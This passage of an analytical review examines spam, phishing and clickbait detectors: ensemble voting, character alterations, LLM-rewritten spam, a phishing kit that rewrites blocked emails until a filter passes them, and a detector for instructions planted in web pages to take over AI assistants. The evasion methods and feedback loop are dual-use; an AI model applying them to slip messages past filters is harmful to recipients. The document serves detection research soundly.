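If an alteration that fools one detector fails against another, using several together should help. Salman and colleagues cite earlier research which found that altered text often fools one model and not another, and that the way a model splits text into tokens has the greatest influence on this. They therefore tested ensembles, groups of detectors that each vote on whether a message is spam, with three rules for counting the votes:

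- Under the minority rule, one vote is enough to flag the message.
- Under the majority rule, more than half the detectors must vote for spam.
- Under the consensus rule, all of them must.

Suppose three detectors each miss 30% of altered spam and wrongly flag 2% of legitimate messages, and their errors are independent. Under the minority rule, a message is flagged if any detector flags it, so the ensemble misses only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of altered spam but wrongly flags 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9% of legitimate messages. The other rules wrongly flag fewer legitimate messages but miss more spam.

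| Rule | Spam missed | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 30% | 2% |
| Minority (any vote counts) | 2.7% | 5.9% |
| Majority | 21.6% | 0.12% |
| Consensus | 65.7% | 0.0008% |

Detectors tend to miss the same messages, because an alteration that removes the evidence one detector uses often removes it for the others too. The three most accurate open models detected 36.0%, 31.9% and 33.2% of the homoglyph spam on their own. If their errors were independent, at least one of them would have caught about 71% of it. In the experiment, the three together caught 45.2%, nine points more than the best model alone.

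Salman and colleagues' own three best classifiers differ more in design. They are BERT; fastText, which represents words by fragments of their spelling; and an LSTM, a neural network that processes words in sequence. The ensemble would have detected 89% of homoglyph spam if their errors had been independent, but it detected 83.4%. This supports the idea that an ensemble needs detectors of different kinds.

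One advantage of shared errors is that the detectors tend to flag the same legitimate messages, so fewer are flagged in total. The three open models together wrongly flagged 0.8% of legitimate messages, compared with the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent.

### The measured trade-off

Salman and colleagues' strongest small ensemble combined fastText, the LSTM and the BERT model they had trained on two alterations. The table compares it with single models and with other ensembles, which also use the minority rule.

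| Filter | Homoglyph spam detected | Unaltered spam missed | Legitimate messages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 41.3% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| BERT, trained on all nine alterations | 99.5% | 1.3% | 0.8% |
| fastText, LSTM and ordinary BERT | 83.4% | 0.4% | 2.9% |
| fastText, LSTM and BERT trained on two alterations | 88.6% | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| All seven of the team's ordinary classifiers | 85.0% | 0.2% | 11.4% |
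| Three best open models | 45.2% | 7.3% | 0.8% |
| Seven open models | 83.4% | 1.9% | 13.9% |

The ensemble with the retrained BERT detected 88.6% of homoglyph spam, compared with 79.7% for that BERT alone. (The paper's text gives 91.4% for the ensemble, but its results table gives 88.6%.) None of the ensemble's three members had trained on homoglyphs, so it improved detection of an alteration that was new to all of them. But the single BERT trained on all nine alterations detected 99.5%, with less than a third of the false positives. An ensemble is therefore most useful against tricks that its builders haven't thought of. If a trick is already known, adding it to the training data works better and blocks fewer real messages.

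False positives matter more outside the laboratory, where most messages are legitimate. If 1,000 of 10,000 incoming messages were spam, the fully trained BERT would catch 987 of them and wrongly flag 74 legitimate ones, so 7% of its flags would be wrong. The small ensemble would catch 995 but wrongly flag 265, or 21% of its flags.

Salman and colleagues present the higher false positive rates of the large ensembles as a consequence of adding detectors. For the open models, nearly all the increase comes from one detector, ngadou_bert, which wrongly flagged 13.0% of legitimate messages by itself. Under the minority rule, the ensemble repeats every one of its false positives. Leaving it out would have avoided most of these errors.

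The paper reports a false-positive rate of 11.4% for the ensemble of the team's own seven classifiers, which does not fit their other results. Under the minority rule, an ensemble cannot wrongly flag more messages than its members do in total, and the seven individual rates add up to only 6.4%. Either one of these measurements is wrong or the classifiers changed between tests.

### Recommended settings

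For one-time passcodes and bank alerts, where a lost message can lock somebody out of an account, Salman and colleagues suggest the majority or consensus rule. They advise operators who prefer the minority rule to use only the three best of the team's own classifiers, or the version with the retrained BERT. For channels full of marketing, they suggest five or seven detectors under the minority rule, although this would wrongly flag 11% to 14% of legitimate messages.

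The paper gives no false positive rates for the majority and consensus rules, but its other figures suggest that the majority rule would rarely flag legitimate messages. The rule needs votes from two of the three classifiers (BERT, fastText and the LSTM), so at least one vote must come from BERT or fastText. Those two wrongly flag 0.30% and 0.34% of legitimate messages, so the majority rule would wrongly flag at most 0.64%.

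However, the majority rule loses most of the protection against altered messages. With the retrained BERT in the group, it detected only 48.6% of homoglyph spam, and the consensus rule detected 20.6%. This is a serious weakness in a filter for banking messages, because criminals who imitate banks have a strong motive to use these alterations. The single BERT trained on all nine alterations looks like a better choice for that traffic. It had 0.8% false positives and detected at least 94% of spam under every alteration tested.

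### Language models and the same alterations

An earlier study from the same group, *SpaLLM-Guard* (Salman and Basta, 2025), suggests that large language models handle altered spelling better. It tested the same nine alterations on six models that had no special training on spam. GPT-4 detected 98.7% of the spam before alteration and at least as much after each of the nine. The detection rate of DeepSeek's model fell from 89.3% to 81.6% with invisible characters but rose with each visible alteration.

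A high detection rate on altered spam is of little use if the model also flags most legitimate messages. Llama 2 70B detected at least 94.9% of altered spam but wrongly flagged 52.6% of ordinary legitimate messages. GPT-4 wrongly flagged only 0.2% but missed 14.3% of the spam in the full test set. Mixtral, an open model, had the best balance after Salman and Basta fine-tuned it on text messages. It missed 1.9% of spam, wrongly flagged 1.0% of legitimate messages and detected at least 97.4% of the spam under every alteration. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may respond differently.

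New spam reduced the performance of older kinds of classifier more than any change of spelling did. Salman and Basta trained several of these classifiers on a collection from 2012 and tested them on spam from 2020 to 2023. A support vector machine that had caught 98% of the old spam caught 7.2% of the new. Mixtral, fine-tuned on the same old messages, caught 81.1% of the new spam, and 92.8% when its instructions included five recent examples.

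### Which words, and how many

Small changes don't always help the sender. In *Evasion Attacks*, a teaching experiment, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) fine-tuned DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, on 4,459 text messages. They then applied a fixed series of mild changes to a few spam messages, substituting characters, adding spaces and ending with a polite phrase. None of the messages they show went from being classified as spam to being classified as legitimate. The model mis­sed one message in its original form but detected it easily after the character substitutions. It missed the message again when the researchers normalised the text first. These are too few messages to establish a rate, but in this case normalising the text removed useful evidence.

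Hotoğlu and colleagues reduced the accuracy of their six email filters far more by selecting which words to alter. They submitted each word separately to an LSTM filter and altered the words it associated most strongly with spam. The table shows the resulting accuracy of three filters on the Enron collection. About half of the test emails were legitimate, so a filter that delivered everything would be about 50% accurate.

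| Alteration | LSTM | DistilBERT | Convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% | 97.3% | 98.9% |
| Word replaced by an unknown token | 55.4% | 55.4% | 88.8% |
| Word deleted | 65.4% | 81.3% | 77.6% |
| Letters inserted | 64.4% | 63.7% | 77.1% |
| Letters swapped | 85.1% | 72.7% | 88.4% |
| Synonym | 96.3% | 93.8% | 97.1% |

Changing letters in a word could impair a filter as much as deleting the word. A spammer would usually prefer to change letters because the reader may still understand the offer. But Hotoğlu and colleagues altered 30% of the characters in each chosen word, which can make the word very hard to read, whereas Salman and colleagues changed only one character per word.

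Which words were altered mattered even more than how they were altered. Inserting letters left the LSTM 64% accurate when Hotoğlu and colleagues used one method to rank the words, but about 96% accurate when they used either of two others. The first method needed only one query per word, and it worked best against the filter that had supplied the scores and against DistilBERT. The convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of neighbouring words, lost less accuracy on most of the alterations, a desirable trait in a member of an ensemble.

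Replacing words with synonyms hardly affected any of the filters, partly because many of the chosen words had no synonym in the program's dictionary, so the messages changed very little. The test is therefore little guide to how the filters would handle spam that a language model has entirely reworded.

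## Spam rewritten by language models

A synonym program changes only individual words, but a language model can rewrite a whole message, changing its vocabulary, sentence structure and tone while keeping the offer and the link. The new version contains no stray spaces, invisible characters or homoglyphs, so normalisation has nothing to remove.

The message in the running example has spam odds of 100:1 because of two incriminating words. Suppose a language model replaces both with neutral phrases, and its businesslike prose includes three words that are each twice as common in ham as in spam. The odds fall to 1:8, a spam probability of 0.11.

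Rewriting spam with a language model also gets around the defences against added innocent words. Splitting the message or giving innocent words no weight does not help when the suspicious words are gone. Rewording a pitch to get past a filter that ignores innocent words used to take spammers extra work, but a language model does it for a fraction of a cent.

### An early test on SpamAssassin

Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a long-outdated OpenAI model, to make spam sound less like spam. They took 2,399 messages from SpamAssassin's public collection, all almost 20 years old. Because SpamAssassin scores headers as well as body text, they prepared two versions of each message. One kept its original headers, apart from anonymised addresses and a new date. The other kept only a few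 basic fields, such as the sender and subject, so that the verdict would depend mainly on the body.

They reworded only messages that SpamAssassin had caught. For comparison, they tried simple word substitution, using a dictionary of milder alternatives for more than 750 spam-like words.

| | Original headers | Minimal headers |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered spam tested | 2,361 | 2,091 |
| Unaltered spam caught | 1,457 | 189 |
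| Reworded messages tested | 1,135 | 137 |
| Reworded messages that passed | 107 (9.4%) | 101 (73.7%) |
| Messages that passed after word substitution | 6 of 1,457 (0.4%) | 0 of 189 |

Rewording clearly worked better than substitution, but the 73.7% comes from a test in which SpamAssassin, without most of the headers, missed 91% of the spam before any rewording. Josten and Weis also report a 95.8% success rate for the whole procedure, but 1,902 of the 2,003 messages behind that figure had passed the filter unaltered. Neither set of headers matches what a real spammer would send, so the true rate for this filter could be far from both results.

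The experiment may not have tested a Bayesian filter. SpamAssassin's Bayesian classifier stays inactive by default until it has learned from 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages. Josten and Weis used the default configuration and do not mention training it, so the verdicts may have come entirely from the handwritten tests. Many of those tests match whole phrases or layout code, which might explain why substituting single words had little effect.

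The reworded messages stayed fairly close in meaning to the originals, averaging about 0.8 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical meaning. A program calculated this score, and no readers judged whether the pitch was still persuasive. GPT-3.5 refused to reword about a fifth of the messages, and the newer GPT-4o blocked nearly 95% of the same requests. Refusals only partly hinder spammers, who can run open-weight models privately. The rewording cost about 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send each new version to thousands of people.

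### Newer classifiers and reworded mail

*Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) tested Gmail's filter, the commercial filter Proofpoint and several classical classifiers on original and reworded phishing emails. According to *AURA* (2026), a paper on email threats, every detector did markedly worse on the reworded versions. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which accuracy fell from 96% to 78% on spam written by ChatGPT.

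Toth and colleagues mention an experiment in which classical models trained on old collections lost up to 40 percentage points on synthetic phishing. The drop may reflect subject as well as style, because messages that a machine writes from scratch differ from the training mail in both. A filter trained on mail from 2005 might also have done badly on human-written phishing from 2025.

Toth and colleagues' own test comes closer to isolating the effect of wording, because the six variants of each email keep its purpose. The variants came in three lengths and named either well-known or invented organisations. When the models saw only the subject and body, Qwen-2.5-72B classified the original and all six variants correctly for 53% of the emails, and Gemini-3.1-Pro did so for 61%. Qwen misclassified all seven versions for 15% of the emails, and Gemini for 14%.

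Qwen classified some versions correctly and others incorrectly for the remaining 32% of emails, and Gemini did so for the remaining 25%, depending on the wording, the length or the name of the organisation. These figures include legitimate emails, and the variants were not attempts to evade a filter. The results still suggest that a sender who can try several versions of a message has a fair chance of finding one that a language model misjudges.

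Kulal and colleagues conclude that their classifiers, which correct spelling and separate words that have run together, remain effective against phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. But fluent prose has few spelling errors to correct, and the test mail had the same weakness as Bhuthegowda's because all the legitimate emails were old Enron messages, whereas the ordinary phishing dated from 2005 onwards. Even so, the reported accuracy of 94.3% and F1 score of 84.4% imply that the classifier wrongly flagged about 5.5% of legitimate messages, if the F1 score refers to the phishing class.

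### How much spam language models write

Nobody can be certain whether a person or a program wrote a particular email. But people wrote nearly all spam before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so a detector that labels an older message as machine-written is probably wrong. Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda therefore calibrated three detectors on older messages and on machine-written emails they had generated themselves. They then ran the detectors on hundreds of thousands of unwanted and malicious emails.

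Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) estimates that by April 2025, language models were writing 51% of the spam but only 14% of business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a colleague or supplier to obtain a payment. These figures come from the most precise of the three detectors, and the researchers consider them conservative.

The date method assumes that human prose hasn't changed much since 2022. If people have started writing more like ChatGPT, or use it to polish their drafts, the detectors will count some human messages as machine-written. The sample is also limited to Barracuda's customers, most of them in countries where English is widely spoken.

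Barracuda found that the machine-written messages were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but were no more urgent than the others. Some reworded the same pitch, which Barracuda compares to the A/B tests marketers use to find the wording that gets the most clicks. Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, quotes the lead author, Wei Hao, as saying that attackers mainly use AI to improve their writing "rather than altering attack strategies".

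Personal details may persuade people more than better writing does. In an experiment with 7,700 participants, described in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, emails that a model had tailored to each recipient got almost three times as many clicks as generic ones. The difference was about the same whether a person or a model had written the generic emails, so the gain came from the personal details. In a smaller trial with 101 people, described in *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), personalised emails from an automated system and from human experts both had a click rate of 54%, compared with 12% for ordinary scam emails.

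### Whether machine-written spam gets through more often

The 51% figure does not show whether machine-written spam is more likely to get past filters, because Barracuda had detected all the emails in the sample. To find out, researchers would have to compare blocked spam with spam that reached the inbox. If machines had written half of the blocked messages but 70% of the delivered ones, for example, that would suggest an advantage. Barracuda and Hao both think that formal, correct prose probably helps messages get past filters, but their study did not measure this.

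Security companies have given conflicting accounts since then. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) presents Proofpoint's argument, made in October, that the signals filters have long relied on are fading, including clumsy language, repeated templates and requests that don't fit the conversation.

Proofpoint's main example is a sender who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each message came from a different account, asked about a different property and used different words. Every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. The link was a genuine Google address that redirected to an unrelated site, so link reputation checks found nothing wrong. A filter that detects repeated text had nothing to match, and one that detects unusual behaviour had no earlier mail from these senders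 to use as a baseline.

This shows how varied wording can defeat particular kinds of detection, but one campaign is little evidence of how often it happens. The Hacker News also reports that the FBI received more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, but those complaints do not show whether AI helped the messages get past a filter. Proofpoint sells the intent-based detection it recommends.

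Six weeks later, Proofpoint gave a much less alarming assessment in *2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026). It acknowledges warnings that AI makes criminals better at email attacks, but says "the reality is much sloppier". Other companies have found both skilful and sloppy attacks. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress found no two identical lures across hundreds of incidents. Huntress takes this as a sign of generative AI, though a simple template that inserts names and dates would also produce non-identical messages.

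KnowBe4's *What AI Can’t Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* describes a phishing page on which the attacker had left the model's comments in the code. They included an explanation in Chinese of how the code avoided automated scanners and a note identifying where it sent the stolen data. Microsoft's *AI vs AI* (2025) reports a phishing campaign that Microsoft detected and blocked. The attackers probably used AI-generated code to hide the payload.

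Proofpoint's two accounts can both be right. A model can write a different, fluent message for each recipient even if the sender is careless about the link, the web page or the sending accounts. Filters that compare texts would then do worse, but filters that check the link, page or accounts might do as well as before.

### TheMailer

Udinmwen (2026), in *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams*, describes TheMailer, a phishing kit that costs $6,000 and runs on the buyer's own servers. The kit tests a scam email against spam filters. If a filter blocks the email, a language model rewrites it and the kit tests it again, until a version passes. The kit also removes patterns typical of machine-written prose. Udinmwen's source is Varonis Threat Labs, a security company's research group.

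These descriptions explain what the kit is for. The seller also promises that a blocked message will eventually reach the inbox, and has every reason to exaggerate this. Supporting the promise would require counting how many messages sent to real recipients were delivered. A message that passes a test has only got past one filter at one moment, and it may fare worse once the sender mails it in bulk and recipients report it.

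Varonis's work on another kit, Bluekit, shows that performance can fall well short of advertising. The control panel examined in *Meet Bluekit* did combine fake websites, domain names and stolen logins in one place. Bluekit also had an AI assistant for drafting campaigns, but Techzine reports that Varonis found it relatively immature, with drafts that had a usable structure but needed further editing.

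The loop itself is technically plausible. SpamGPT, a toolkit described in TechRadar's *A CRM for cybercriminals*, already let senders check whether test messages had reached an inbox, and Josten and Weis showed how cheap the rewriting is. The feedback also matters more than it may seem. If each rewrite has a probability *p* of passing, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* versions passes is

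$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With the 9.4% that Josten and Weis measured using original headers, ten rewrites would succeed 63% of the time.

Real attempts are not independent, because every version carries the same link and often comes from the same sender. If the filter blocks the message because of its link, rewording the text will not help. The loop is therefore most useful against filters that rely heavily on text. Unlike Lowd and Meek's query attacks on linear filters, it is not guaranteed to succeed, but the sender does not need to know what the filter measures.

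### Training on paraphrases

The retraining loop that Li and colleagues proposed in 2016 needed a program to predict the spammer's disguises, which a language model can now do. *MultiPhishGuard* (2025) uses GPT-4o to write variants of emails that might fool its detector, and feeds the detector's mistakes back to GPT-4o so that the next variants are harder to classify. GPT-4o rewrites legitimate emails as well as phishing emails. If only the spam in its training data were machine-written, a classifier could learn to block anyone who uses a chatbot to polish a letter.

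The risk of blocking legitimate mail because a language model wrote it is growing. Mimecast's *How ChatGPT upended email* shows machine writing increasing in both legitimate and malicious mail. If language models wrote 51% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail, knowing that a model wrote a message would multiply the odds that it was spam by only about 2.5. A filter that blocked every machine-written message would block a fifth of legitimate mail.

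*Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* (2025) reports 96% accuracy using 60 measures of writing style, such as the number of commands and the use of "I". Teesside University notes two limitations of the study: it tested only 63 emails and used only GPT-4. The method also relies on style, which TheMailer is supposed to disguise.

Most evidence that paraphrase training works comes from related tasks. Kulal and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial training raised the F1 score of a BERT phishing classifier from 86.2% to 91.7%, though the altered examples were not necessarily paraphrases. Liu, Ma and Vorobeychik (2026) test paraphrase training more directly in *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text*. Their detector flags sentences meant to take control of an AI assistant, such as an instruction in a web page to send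 money to a stranger. Attackers can reword these sentences as easily as spam.

Liu and colleagues trained the detector on a mixture of original and reworded attacks. In simplified form, the training minimises

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{reworded}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{original}}$$

where *L* is the detector's error on each kind of data and *α* sets the emphasis on reworded attacks. At *α* = 0, this is ordinary training. Raising *α* often made the detector considerably harder to evade, but the assistant completed fewer of its legitimate tasks. The size of this loss varied between areas such as banking and travel.

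They also compared the paraphrases with a shortcut that changes the numbers representing a sentence without producing text. Training on the paraphrases usually worked somewhat better. A language model wrote them without access to the detector's results, so they were weaker than the attacks in the final test, which adapted to the detector. The training still helped, which is encouraging because a spam filter's builders cannot know in advance which rewrites a kit will produce. But a spam filter needs a far lower false positive rate than most research detectors have, and this experiment did not measure that rate for email.

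### Judging what the message asks for

Proofpoint proposes checking what the sender wants the recipient to do instead of whether the message looks unusual. Scammers can change almost everything else by rewording the message, but they need the request to make any money.

Language models are fairly good at identifying what the sender of an email wants the recipient to do. Toth and colleagues asked five models whether the sender of each of 99 emails wanted the recipient to follow a link, open an attachment or reply, or whether the request was unclear. They ran every model five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the right answer in all five runs for 98% of the emails, while Qwen 2.5-7B, a much smaller model, did so for 62%.

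Identifying the request in a message does not show whether it is honest, because banks also send links, colleagues send attachments and customers invite estate agents to video meetings. Proofpoint's example was suspicious because more than 30 strangers made the same request to one company, which a filter can notice only by comparing conversations across the company's staff. Ordinary spam is even harder to identify, because welcome marketing mail contains the same requests.

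*Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* also tested how well language models detect phishing emails. The best result was a 97.25% detection rate with no false positives. Asking a model whether an email was suspicious worked better than asking about the email's intention. The more general question lets the model consider the whole message, including the request.

Running a language model on every message takes a lot of computation. Rspamd (2024), the project behind an open-source mail filter, called this impractical and built its model as a separate component so that it would not slow down the main filter. An operator can reduce the load by using the model only for messages that faster checks leave uncertain, but a reworded message that those checks confidently accept will then never reach the model.

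### Sender and link signals

Rewriting the body of a message does not change where it came from or where its links lead. In Josten and Weis's results, a much smaller share of the reworded messages passed SpamAssassin when it also had the original headers. Montti (2026), in *Google Research Shows How AI Spam Can Be Detected*, reports Google research that similarly suggests filters judging content quality may no longer be enough against AI-generated spam.

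Toth and colleagues measured the effect on language models by adding the sender, links and attachment names to the subject and body.

| Result | Qwen, text only | Qwen, with sender and links | Gemini, text only | Gemini, with sender and links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing emails classified as valid | 1,190 | 882 | 33 | 13 |
| Share of ordinary spam caught | 25.1% | 19.1% | 28.7% | 24.7% |

The extra information also reduced the number of valid emails that Gemini mistook for phishing from 398 to 215. But much of this information was artificial. A language model had filled in missing links under rules that gave phishing emails deceptive or invented domains but let spam and legitimate emails use real company domains. The links therefore partly revealed which emails were phishing, and made spam look more legitimate. A phishing email sent from a hijacked account with a genuine Google redirect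 would not contain such clear evidence.

Writing about SpamGPT, Daniel Kelley of Varonis recommends sender authentication, a set of standards (SPF, DKIM and DMARC) that let the receiving server check whether a domain's owner authorised a message. These standards make it harder to send mail in a bank's name, however the message is worded. They do not stop someone who registers a new domain or writes from a real mailbox, as the sender in Proofpoint's example did.

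### Limiting feedback to senders

A spammer using a kit that rewrites blocked messages has to find out which ones were blocked. If a provider could stop the sender after three attempts, the 63% chance of success in the earlier calculation would fall to 26%. The attempts are hard to recognise because the versions share little text, but the provider could link them by destination, sending machine or the way the test accounts behave. It could also limit how much mail from unknown senders a new account can receive.

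A provider can also make a sender's tests less informative by checking messages again after delivery. A message might reach the sender's test inbox and then disappear from other people's inboxes an hour later, when the link turns out to be harmful or the first recipients report it. This misleads the sender without the deliberate misclassification that Lowd and Meek objected to in random wrong answers. However, some recipients are exposed for that hour, and rechecking does little against a sender who has bought the same filter and can test messages on a private copy.

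## Clickbait headlines rewritten to pass a detector

Publishers can use a language model to reword clickbait headlines as easily as spammers reword spam. It is harder to tell whether a reworded headline has evaded a detector than whether reworded spam has, because the headline may no longer be clickbait.

### What detectors learned to look for

Clickbait headlines share a few devices that a program can count. One is forward reference, which means referring to something without naming it, as in "This actor fell ...". Others are pronouns that address the reader, numbers that introduce a list, superlatives, stock phrases such as "you won't believe", and question or exclamation marks.

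In *Stop Clickbait* (2016), Chakraborty, Paranjape and colleagues built an early detector on features like these. According to Pujahari and Sisodia's *Clickbait Detection using Multiple Categorization Techniques* (2020), the clickbait headlines in its dataset came from sites such as BuzzFeed and ViralNova, and the ordinary ones from Wikinews, a news site written by volunteers. A classifier can therefore do well on this dataset by learning to tell BuzzFeed's house style from Wikinews's.

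Potthast and Hagen (2018), in *The Clickbait Challenge 2017*, report that detectors tested on such headlines reached F1 scores of about 0.95, but warn that flaws in the data make these scores unreliable. Their own collection has 38,517 tweets, with clickbait and ordinary posts taken from the same 27 large news publishers. Five people rated each tweet on a four-point scale from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting. Even after the researchers merged the scale into two classes, agreement between raters was only 0.36, where 1 is perfect. The best of the 13 detectors in the challenge had an F1 score of 0.68. It caught 65% of the clickbait, and 72% of the posts it flagged were clickbait. Cao (2017), in *Machine Learning Based Detection of Clickbait Posts in Social Media*, describes an entry that started with 331 features, kept the 60 most useful and had an F1 score of 0.61.

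Some detectors also measure how formal a headline is. Pujahari and Sisodia use the formula

$$F=\frac{\text{nouns}+\text{adjectives}+\text{prepositions}+\text{articles}-\text{pronouns}-\text{verbs}-\text{adverbs}-\text{interjections}+100}{2}$$

where each term is a percentage of the headline's words. They treat a score above 60 as a sign of an ordinary headline.

Transformers learn from the whole text, but style still matters a great deal. *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026) combined BERT with 18 counts of punctuation, length and parts of speech. On 32,000 headlines from sites including BuzzFeed and Wikinews, the full detector was 96.9% accurate, and the counts alone reached 88%. Question marks, exclamation marks, pronouns and headline length mattered most. *Click it or Leave it* (Michaluk, Kubita and colleagues, 2026) added 15 measures of style to embeddings, which are numbers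 that represent a text's meaning, and raised its detector's F1 score from 0.86 to 0.91. Gemini-3 Flash, a large language model given only instructions and a few examples, scored 0.84.

A writer can change every one of these stylistic features without touching the article.

### Six rewrites of each headline

Hasan, Soumik and Shahid (2026), in *Emotion-Aware Clickbait Attack in Social Media*, tested what happens when an attacker rewrites clickbait headlines to pass a detector. Their hypothetical attacker posts clickbait as comments under other people's posts. They matched each of 15,999 clickbait headlines with the Reddit post closest to it in meaning, from a pool of 118,447. Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, then rewrote the headlines in six styles, and two classifiers judged the originals and the rewrites.

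One classifier was BERT. The other was probably DeBERTa, the name used in both the method description and the list of settings, although it appears as RoBERTa in the results. The table shows the share of headlines that each classifier labelled as clickbait.

| Version | DeBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.98% | 99.91% |
| Casual | 80.3% | 98.6% |
| Humorous | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| Clickbait | 73.7% | 97.7% |
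| Neutral | 63.6% | 89.3% |
| Inspirational | 56.8% | 96.3% |
| Formal | 46.8% | 85.3% |

DeBERTa let through more than half of the formal rewrites, and BERT let through about one in seven. Phi-3 wrote the rewrites without feedback from the classifiers. An attacker who could test all six versions of a headline and post one that passed would do at least as well as with formal rewrites alone.

The misclassification rates in this table run from 1.4% to 53.2%. The abstract's range of 2.58% to 30.63% comes from a separate comparison based on a curiosity score.

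In Hasan and colleagues' table, formal and neutral rewrites were among the three hardest styles for both classifiers, while openly clickbait rewrites were among the easier ones. Formal and neutral rewrites are presumably the least emotional, so these results conflict with the paper's conclusion that emotionally charged phrasing which leaves out information weakens detection most. One would expect these results from classifiers that rely on style, because formal prose drops the pronouns, slang and exclamation marks that they learned to associate with clickbait.

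### The curiosity score

To measure emotion, Hasan and colleagues used a program that assigns each text one of 28 emotion labels. They converted the label into three numbers between 0 and 1. Valence (*V*) is how pleasant the emotion is, arousal (*A*) is how stirring it is, and dominance (*D*) is how much in control a person feels. The "curiosity gap" of a text *x* is then

$$CG(x)=A_x(1-D_x)+V_x$$

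The first term is large when a text is stirring but leaves the reader without a sense of control, a combination the researchers interpret as an urge to click for the answer. The second term raises the score for pleasant emotions. A headline with arousal 0.8, dominance 0.3 and valence 0.5 scores 0.8 × (1 − 0.3) + 0.5 = 1.06. A calmer version with arousal 0.4, dominance 0.6 and the same valence scores 0.66.

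This formula does not measure missing information, so a headline that tells the whole story of a dramatic rescue could score as high as one that withholds the ending. The valence term also lowers the score of angry headlines, although Michaluk and colleagues note that "rage bait" uses outrage to attract readers.

The sign of the next formula is a more serious problem. Hasan and colleagues define the change in curiosity between a post *p* and the comment *c* as

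$$\Delta CG=CG(p)-CG(c)$$

If the post scores 0.66 and the comment 1.06, the formula gives a change of −0.40. But the paper says a large positive change means the comment is more stirring than the post, so either the formula or the description is backwards.

This affects one of their main findings. DeBERTa detected 72.7% of the rewrites with the lowest values of ΔCG and 69.4% of those with the highest, while BERT detected 97.4% and 94.7%. Hasan and colleagues infer that arousing more curiosity makes clickbait harder to detect. If they calculated ΔCG as printed, the result means that arousing more curiosity makes it easier to detect.

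The gap may have little to do with curiosity. Neutral rewrites, which both classifiers often missed, made up 28.9% of the group with the highest values but at most 3.6% of the group with the lowest. If the detection rate for each style were the same in both groups, the different mix of styles would produce a gap of about two points for either classifier, compared with the measured gaps of 3.4 points for DeBERTa and 2.7 for BERT.

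### Headlines the classifiers had already seen

Hasan and colleagues trained both classifiers on what they call the full clickbait dataset and took their test clickbait from the same dataset, so the original headlines seem to have been in the training data. This would explain why DeBERTa missed only about three of the 15,999.

The paper on the 2026 experiment identifies its dataset as the one from the Clickbait Challenge, but *Multimodal Clickbait Detection by De-confounding Biases Using Causal Representation Inference* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports only 9,276 clickbait posts in that collection. The experiment's figure of 15,999 matches the number of clickbait headlines among the 32,000 that Chawla and colleagues used. An *ASONAM 2017 presentation* credits a set of 32,000 labelled headlines to Chakraborty and colleagues. The experiment therefore appears to have used the collection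 that contrasts BuzzFeed with Wikinews, in which formal wording is an especially strong sign of an ordinary headline. A classifier trained on posts from a single group of publishers might have lost less performance.

Chawla and colleagues' detector was about 97% accurate on headlines from this collection that it had not seen in training. If BERT would have done about as well on unseen headlines, then casual, humorous and clickbait rewrites did not really reduce its accuracy. Its drop on formal rewrites and all of DeBERTa's drops are too large to explain this way.

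The test also contained no ordinary headlines, so it could not measure the false positive rate. A classifier that labelled everything as clickbait would have scored 100% in every row. Rewriting ordinary headlines in the same six styles would also have shown whether the classifiers were reacting to the headlines' content or to Phi-3's prose.

### Hiding clickbait and curing it

Suppose a council is closing a swimming pool until May for urgent repairs, and a local news site publishes the first of these invented headlines. The other two are possible rewrites.

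| Headline | Formality score | Does it give the news? |
|---|---|---|
| You Won't Believe What Happened to Your Local Pool | 33 | No |
| Council Announces Major Decision on Future of Local Pool | 89 | No |
| Council Closes Local Pool Until May for Urgent Repairs | 89 | Yes |

The second headline is still clickbait, though it sounds like ordinary news. Readers have to click to learn what the council decided, and "future" makes a temporary closure sound more serious than it is. The third gives the news, so it is no longer clickbait. Both have nine words, eight that raise the formality score and one verb that lowers it, so they score the same. A detector that passes both is wrong only about the second.

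Hasan and colleagues counted every rewrite that passed the detector as a mistake by the detector. They assumed, without having anyone check, that each rewrite kept the headline's meaning and was still clickbait. But they also say that informative rewrites should lower the curiosity score, which implies that rewriting can make a headline less like clickbait.

Phi-3 probably removed the clickbait from fewer headlines than an editor would have, because it did not have the articles and could only guess at missing facts. But it could remove exaggeration, and some headlines in this collection leave out very little. For example, a formal version of "18 Things You'll Only Know If You're Not A Morning Person" might read "Eighteen Common Experiences of People Who Dislike Mornings", which many readers would accept as a plain description of the article.

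This uncertainty could greatly change the result. Suppose readers judged that 30% of the formal rewrites were no longer clickbait, and DeBERTa had passed all of those. Its miss rate on the remaining clickbait would then be 33% instead of 53%. If half the rewrites were no longer clickbait, the miss rate could be as low as 6%.

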